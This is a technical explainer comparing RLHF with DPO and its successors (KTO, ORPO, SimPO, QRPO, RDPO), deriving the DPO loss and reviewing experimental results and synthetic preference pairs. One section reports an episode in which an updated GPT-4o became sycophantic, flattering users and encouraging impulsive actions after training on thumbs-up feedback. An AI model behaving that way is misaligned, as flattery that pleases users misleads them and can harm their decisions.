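# Choosing a preference objective after DPO: which parts of RLHF are necessary, and for whom

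## The RLHF pipeline and what DPO removed from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model starts as a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Prediction alone does not make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a training program could maximize, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. RLHF converts many such choices into a score and adjusts the model until its answers score well.

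Classic RLHF uses paired comparisons, a learned reward model, a frozen reference model, a penalty on drift from that reference, and fresh samples from the model in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can aim at the same optimum with one ordinary loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, arrived when many groups outside the big laboratories were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Variants soon followed, and some removed more parts. How much of the original pipeline a developer still needs depends on the available data, computing power and reward signal.

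### The classic pipeline

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, assembled the five parts around the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and used them to steer the style of short texts and to write summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. Most people now mean this version when they say RLHF. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

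Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any of the five parts. It trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses, so that the model already answers in roughly the right form. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way on responses that labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model in training is usually called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

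Paired comparisons are the raw data for the rest of the pipeline. A labeler ranks two or more responses to a prompt, and the ranking is split into preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so this method produces many pairs with little labeling effort. The choices are noisy, though, as labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

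The reward model extends these judgments to responses that no labeler has read. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, for one that outputs a score. Since the data consist of choices and not scores, they also need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses with rewards *r*, the probability that a labeler prefers the first response is

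$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on this property.

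The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, normally the SFT checkpoint. It computes the log-probability of a response given a prompt.

The drift penalty takes in that number along with the policy's own log-probability for the same response, and gives out an amount to subtract from the reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, the difference between the two log-probabilities is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. Reward and penalty together make up the KL-regularized objective:

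$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for this penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model is still accurate. In their style tasks, where labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

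How strong the KL penalty needs to be depends partly on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed penalty coefficient β of 0.05 in its reinforcement learning runs, but lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters, which worked better with a weaker penalty. The paper's explanation is that a policy has a harder time exploiting the errors of a better reward model.

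The policy generates new responses, or rollouts, to unlabeled prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them. The responses must be new because the objective averages over the policy's own responses, which change as the policy does. Developers turned to reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. Their usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy.

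PPO adds one more network, the critic, which estimates the expected reward partway through a response. PPO then reinforces tokens according to how far the outcome exceeds that estimate. The critic is not part of the KL-regularized objective. It makes PPO's updates less erratic, and some other reinforcement learning algorithms work without it.

### What sits in memory

Classic RLHF therefore holds four models in memory at once: the policy and critic, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. *HetRL* (2025), a paper on running this training across mixed hardware, splits one PPO step into six tasks. The policy generates responses; the reward model, reference model and critic each process them; then the training code updates the policy and the critic. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory this takes at more than three times that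 of SFT. It estimates about 220 GB for Llama 7B with a batch size of one, more than two 80 GB GPUs can hold.

Models in training account for most of the memory use. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives 16 bytes per parameter for a model trained with Adam and 2 bytes for a frozen model. Training with Adam takes more because it requires storing gradients and running averages as well as the weights. PPO trains the policy and the critic and keeps the reward and reference models frozen, so with four models of equal size it needs 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 bytes per parameter. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model and needs 18. Removing the critic saves 16 bytes per parameter, and removing the reward model saves 2.

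That arithmetic assumes the four models are the same size, but developers have often made them different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a critic that started as a copy of it, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. On the same byte counts, those two networks would add only about 3% to the memory needed for the policy and the reference. Santacroce and colleagues went further with LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the base weights unchanged. Switching off the add-ons turns the policy back into the reference model, and by using separate add-ons for the policy and the critic, they fitted all four roles onto one base network.

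Newer reinforcement learning methods have narrowed the memory gap with DPO. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, works without a critic by sampling several responses per prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory. By the byte counts above, GRPO with a full-sized reward model needs 20 bytes per parameter, compared with 18 for DPO. Memory is therefore now a weak argument for DPO, though it was a strong one against the PPO of 2023. GRPO still has to generate responses during training, which *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) named as the main reason RLHF is slow.

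### Deriving DPO in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-regularized objective and derived its exact solution analytically. The derivation is short, and every later argument about what DPO preserves goes back to one of its steps.

*Find the optimal policy.* The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the objective amounts to maximizing the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution:

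$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize for each prompt then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$.

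Earlier researchers had derived this formula, but it was hard to use because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of length 20 alone.

*Invert it.* Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of its own optimal policy. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which requires only two log-probabilities to compute, but the second term is still intractable.

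*Substitute into Bradley–Terry.* The probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards, and each reward now has the form above. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the implicit rewards of the two responses, and the probability becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\big[s_1 + \beta\log Z(x)\big] - \big[s_2 + \beta\log Z(x)\big]\Big)$$

*Cancel the partition function.* Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same β log *Z*(*x*) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown π\*, ask for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

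$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response under the policy in training, $m_\theta$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the average runs over all preference pairs. The formula is the classic pipeline's reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Minimizing it replaces both the reward-modeling and reinforcement learning stages, because the resulting policy is already optimal for its implicit reward.

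Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO loses no generality by considering only rewards equal to β times a log-ratio, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Every family of such equivalent functions has exactly one member of this form, and DPO searches among those members.

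### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, one half when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the chosen response, so pairs in this last group have almost no further effect.

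The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On a summarization task, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" for line after line. Unlikelihood training can keep pushing the probability of rejected responses towards zero without limit, which damages the rest of the model's output too.

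To see how the loss works, suppose the chosen response in a pair has 20 tokens, the rejected one has 40, and β is 0.1, the default in the original DPO code.

| Response | Tokens | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | 40 | −60 | −62 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the policy implies a 60% chance that a labeler prefers the chosen response, and the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same network, every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of about 0.69, and a gradient weight of 0.5. This pair's gradient weight has since fallen to 0.4.

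The margin is only 0.4 because β is small. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 7.4 times less likely. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response without adjusting for length, so the token counts don't enter the calculation. The absolute levels don't affect the result either. If the policy had moved to −42 and −66, both responses would be less likely than before, but the margin would still be 0.4 and the loss 0.51.

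### What is left to run, and how well it ran

A DPO run needs a policy, a reference model and a file of preference pairs. Ideally, the responses in that file come from the reference model. Developers who use a public dataset often cannot arrange this, so Rafailov and colleagues recommended that they first run SFT on the chosen responses to make the reference model more like the source of the data. The reference model doesn't have to stay in memory during training, because its log-probabilities never change and can be computed once and stored. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that this cuts peak memory by about 50%. A developer who trains every parameter will probably save less, because a frozen copy takes up only 2 of the 18 bytes per parameter.

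The original experiments covered three tasks and models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone using GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore plot reward against drift over 22 runs, and DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of drift. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The dialogue test provides less evidence about PPO, since the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than a base model with no preference training. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses, as a rough stand-in for PPO.

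In the sentiment experiment, DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same optimum, and DPO could not have beaten a perfect optimizer with the true reward, so the gap must come from how close each run got to that optimum. Tuning may explain part of the gap. A proof that two objectives share a solution therefore does not show which solution training will reach.

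### Two senses of "necessary"

A part of RLHF can be necessary in two senses: the proof linking the loss to the RLHF optimum fails without it, or models trained without it are worse. A part can be necessary in one sense but not the other, and much of the argument over DPO comes from confusing the two.

The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which real data violate. Raheja and Pochhi's (2026) survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, points out that people's preferences can be cyclic and that different labelers want different things, neither of which a single reward score can represent. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first is that a score for each response can replace preferences between responses. The second is that a reward model fitted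 to collected data will still be accurate on the new responses a policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first, and it improved models anyway.

Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. They add that DPO is guaranteed to reach that optimum only if the dataset covers every response any policy might give. No dataset of a few tens of thousands of pairs comes close to that coverage. DPO and RLHF are therefore equivalent only in an ideal case, and it takes experiments to determine how far a real run departs from it.

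The critic is the reverse case. For years, nearly everyone who ran PPO on language models trained one because the updates were too noisy otherwise, even though it doesn't appear in the objective and the theory doesn't require it.

DPO's best-known successors change different parts of the classic pipeline. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes how the loss limits drift. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labeled good or bad. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) remove the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi also count ORPO's imitation term and SimPO's target margin as regularization, but neither measures distance from an earlier model, so the drift penalty entry below is "dropped" for both methods. "Made implicit" means that the policy's own probabilities serve the same function without a separate network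 or an explicit term. The entries describe each method's standard form, which uses a fixed dataset for every method except PPO, but a developer can always generate new responses, have them judged, and train again with any of these losses.

| Method | Paired comparisons | Reward model | Reference model | Drift penalty | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
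| DPO | kept | made implicit | kept | made implicit | dropped |
| IPO | kept | made implicit | kept | made implicit | dropped |
| KTO | dropped | made implicit | kept | made implicit | dropped |
| ORPO | kept | made implicit | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| SimPO | kept | made implicit | dropped | dropped | dropped |

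## Are paired comparisons necessary?

DPO needs paired responses because its derivation has to eliminate the intractable term β log *Z*(*x*), which cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. Many developers instead have one response per prompt, labeled with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a score, so they have to handle that term another way.

### What a pair supplies

By the formula for the implicit reward, the optimal policy gives a response more probability than the reference model did only if the response's reward exceeds β log *Z*(*x*). This threshold varies by prompt and is high where the reference model already earns high rewards. Suppose a grader marks answers out of 10, and the reference model typically gets 3 for a hard proof and 8 for a recipe. A proof that scores 6 should become more likely, and a recipe that scores 6 less likely, so the score alone doesn't determine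 which way to change an answer's probability. Two answers to the same prompt have the same threshold, so training can compare them without estimating it.

Comparisons are also easier to collect and less noisy than ratings, according to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). But a comparison records only which response is better, so the dataset entry looks the same whether both responses are excellent or both are useless.

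### How KTO learns from single responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues built KTO for data in which every response has its own label, desirable or undesirable. One of their earlier experiments had suggested that such labels might be enough. In it, an offline version of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1 did about as well as DPO on every model except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama.

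The shape of KTO's loss function comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people measure an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, each further dollar matters less to them, and losses affect them more than equal gains. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO applies the same idea to the probability of a response, in four steps.

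The log-ratio for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is $\ell_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Multiplying it by β gives DPO's implicit reward.

KTO measures the log-ratio against a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Computing this properly would require fresh samples from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead shift the responses in a small batch by one place, so that each prompt is paired with the response to a different prompt, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. The estimate is biased but takes little compute, and no gradient flows through it. Because the whole batch shares one estimate, $z_0$ doesn't adjust for the difficulty of individual prompts, so whoever judges the responses good or bad has to make that adjustment.

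*Turn the difference into a value.* The value function is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-\ell_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid stands in for Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which made training numerically unstable.

The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. These weights set how much each class counts.

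In the earlier example, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −2, so the pair's DPO loss is 0.51 at β = 0.1. KTO treats them as two unrelated examples. With a reference point of 0 and both weights at 1, the chosen response has a value of σ(0.1 × 2), or about 0.55, so its loss is about 0.45. The rejected response is equally far below the reference point, so its loss is also about 0.45.

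If the reference point $z_0$ rises to 1, the loss on the chosen response rises to about 0.48 and the loss on the rejected one falls to about 0.43. A policy that makes good responses more likely by drifting from the reference model everywhere at once also raises $z_0$, so its loss does not improve. KTO therefore keeps a version of the drift penalty.

If both log-ratios fall, to −2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one, DPO's loss stays the same. With the reference point at 0, KTO's loss rises to 0.55 on the chosen response and falls to 0.35 on the rejected one. The sum barely changes, so KTO doesn't rule out this fall, but it does penalize the chosen response's decline separately.

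DPO also gives the most weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas KTO's gradient weight is largest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. A desirable response with a log-ratio of −50 has less than 3% of the peak weight. This helps if the label was a mistake, but the model may never learn a response that was merely hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn of underfitting for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to counter it.

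The KTO paper gives a rule of thumb for the class weights: the weight on desirable examples times their number should be between 1 and 1.5 times the same product for undesirable examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U$ at 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The rule gives gains at least as much influence as losses, whereas the loss aversion that inspired the method gives losses more. For tasks like preventing toxic output, the paper suggests giving undesirable examples more total weight.

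### The original KTO experiments

The tests date from 2024 and used Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and first-generation Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all of which are now old. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on three public preference datasets and split each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the responses SFT would have imitated.

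After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Response length may be one reason, since DPO without SFT produced models that rambled and invented whole conversations, whereas KTO kept responses about as long as before.

The gap between KTO and DPO varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a model derived from Mistral 7B scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a coding test, the two were within a point of each other. The math gap is large, but it comes from one model and one dataset. Replacing KTO's value function with DPO's logarithmic one lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points, while removing the reference point lowered it by 4, so the shape of the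 loss mattered more on that benchmark than the reference point's estimate of drift.

KTO also needed surprisingly few desirable responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of them for Llama 7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO. On Mistral 7B, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO trained on the remaining data won 63.1% of comparisons against the SFT targets, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO with all the pairs. The 90% confidence intervals extend more than three points either way, so the safe conclusion is that giving up the pairs did not hurt KTO.

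These results don't settle how KTO performs on real thumbs data. In these experiments, a response was labeled desirable because it had beaten another answer to the same prompt, so the labels didn't depend on how hard the prompt was. This was true even in the run with one response per prompt. But a user's thumbs-down may reflect a hard question as much as a poor answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is binary to begin with, especially if one class is much larger. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the data contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise. They support their expectation about KTO with a proof that DPO's optimum can favor the answer that only a minority of labelers prefer. This happens only if the reference model favors the minority's answer strongly enough. At β = 0.1, the reference model must make that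 answer about 1.5 times as likely as the majority's when the majority is 51%, and 58 times as likely when it is 60%. The exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective also has this property.

Later researchers have disagreed about how useful KTO is. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual, citing its tolerance of unbalanced labels. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) leaves it out of its comparisons, partly because KTO had performed worse than DPO and SimPO on similar benchmarks in the SimPO paper.

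### Learning from scores

A score carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two responses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the winner of a pair may not be better than what the model already writes, in which case DPO can do harm by making the winner more likely. Matrenok and colleagues describe the opposite case, where both responses are better than the model's own but DPO still makes one of them less likely.

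QRPO, the method proposed by Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that *Z*(*x*) is known in advance. *Z*(*x*) is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and estimating it by sampling is impractical because a few rare, very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. An earlier method, DRO, learns the term by training a value function alongside the policy, which gives up much of DPO's simplicity.

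It replaces each score with a quantile: the share of the reference model's own responses to that prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For rewards spread like that, the average has an exact formula that is the same for every prompt, and training becomes a regression on single responses:

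$$Z_q = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At β = 0.1, the threshold $\beta \log Z_q$ is about 0.77, so a response that beats 77% of the reference model's answers should keep its original probability. One that beats them all should become 10 times as likely, and a median one about one-fifteenth as likely. Each response's probability should stop changing once it reaches this fixed target, whereas DPO has no such stopping point.

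The quantiles require extra work before training. Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and scored each one. For one of their two chat datasets, they used only a single reference response. The quantile is then 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. This is effectively a paired comparison, but unlike an ordinary pair, it measures the response against the model's current level.

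The experiments trained 225 models per method and used one reward model both to score QRPO's responses and to rank the pairs for DPO and SimPO. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test with an AI judge, and its length-controlled win rate is the share of wins after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. On this measure, a Llama 8B model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset reached 49.8% with QRPO, 47.0% with SimPO and 39.4% with DPO. A Mistral 7B model trained on the same data scored 38.8% with all three methods. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and SimPO 22.3%. QRPO was therefore at least as good as DPO in these tests, but the margin depended heavily on the starting model. Unlike DPO, QRPO also needs a reward model, except in tasks like coding where tests supply the score.

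A family of open Swiss models has been trained with both approaches at larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) adopted a length-normalized version of QRPO, which performed much like DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion. For the next release, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO but not QRPO among the training stages, with pairs built from a pool of annotated responses. The DPO stage raised the average on the development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion one. The switch is weak evidence against QRPO, because Xu and colleagues changed much of the post-training recipe at the same time.

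Matrenok and colleagues also found a side effect of turning scores into pairs. They used a reward model trained not to favor long answers, yet policies trained with DPO and SimPO still showed a clear link between length and implicit reward. Policies trained with QRPO did not, nor did those trained with REBEL, which fits the difference between two responses' scores. Since REBEL also trains on pairs, the benefit seems to come from keeping the scores rather than from dropping the pairs.

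Viano and colleagues build on much the same idea. They keep DPO's pairs and add the rating gap, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. Their simplest method, RDPO, subtracts the gap from DPO's margin $m_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the rating gap, and a larger β₁ means less trust in the ratings. For a pair with a margin of 0.4, a rating term of 0.3 raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.64, so training continues to widen the margin. If the two responses have equal ratings, the loss is the same as DPO's. A second version, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss a penalty on the squared difference between the margin and the rating gap. The penalty reduces the margin if it overshoots, and the method works even when the ratings and the comparisons cover different responses.

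The theoretical case for ratings is that paired choices provide little information about the size of large reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. Telling these gaps apart from choices alone takes many labels. Viano and colleagues show that the known guarantees for methods like DPO worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows, and that accurate ratings remove this dependence. Ratings still help when they are moderately noisy.

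In experiments on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the best average win rate and ML-RDPO the second best. Both beat DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only the ranking, and Distilled DPO, which uses only the ratings. Developers who have ratings for both responses therefore have reason to keep both the paired comparison and the ratings.

### Who has which data, and the trouble with thumbs

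Academic datasets mostly contain pairs because the methods that worked best required them. Some of those pairs were made from scores, such as GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and a developer who downloads the paired version of that dataset can often recover the rating gap at no cost. A company with a running product gets many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single responses, but few of its users will read two answers and choose between them.

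Such logs can mislead, even though they look ideal for KTO, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In the company's view, this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer, so their feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

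OpenAI's checks before launch had a related weakness, because one of them used the same kind of signal as the training. The company tried the model on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results looked good, and although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, OpenAI launched it anyway. It later called that decision wrong.

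OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several reward signals in reinforcement learning, not with KTO, so the episode is evidence about the data rather than KTO's loss. A team that ran KTO on these ratings alone would have no primary reward signal to keep flattery in check. It would have to strictly limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, or screen the labels before training. Paired comparisons wouldn't remove the problem, because a labeler can also prefer the more flattering of two answers.

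### Cheap synthetic pairs

KTO's main practical appeal in 2024 was that it didn't need pairs, which were scarce and expensive. They have since become less so. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made useful pairs with two small models and no labeler. For each prompt, they took the chosen response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without checking which was better. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs.

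They used about 265,000 such pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an open post-training project. Tülu 3's own preference data used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and judgments from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

| Preference training of the Tülu 3 8B SFT model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
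| DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| SimPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 62.4 |
| DPO, same Qwen responses with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, so the trained model well outperformed the better of its two teachers. A model can't make this gain by imitating weaker models' answers. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback down to answers from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama's average on a shorter list of benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, paired with still weaker ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

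In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, until nearly every word was a heading. SFT moves a model towards the example answers, while DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the two answers in a pair, even if both have fewer headings than the model already writes. The result also shows a weakness of pairs, because nothing in the data indicated how many headings were enough.

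The pairs have to meet some conditions. Geng and colleagues paired responses from seven Qwen models in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate the responses on a five-point scale. Performance rose with the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The chosen responses also had to be roughly as good as those of the model being trained, which may be why pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models helped less. Training did harm when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one. The probability of both responses fell during training, and since both were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model being trained could write, that model may have been unlearning good behavior. Matrenok and colleagues and Viano and colleagues had this failure in mind when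 they argued for scores.

The choice of pairwise loss mattered less than the choice of pairs. After a search over SimPO's learning rate, margin settings and dataset size, SimPO scored 62.4 on the best dataset, against 63.4 for DPO. About 70% of that gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO led by 7.7 points, and SimPO scored higher on both coding tests. Geng and colleagues didn't test KTO on these responses. Training with KTO would have required treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as good in themselves, although many were no better than what the trained model could already write.

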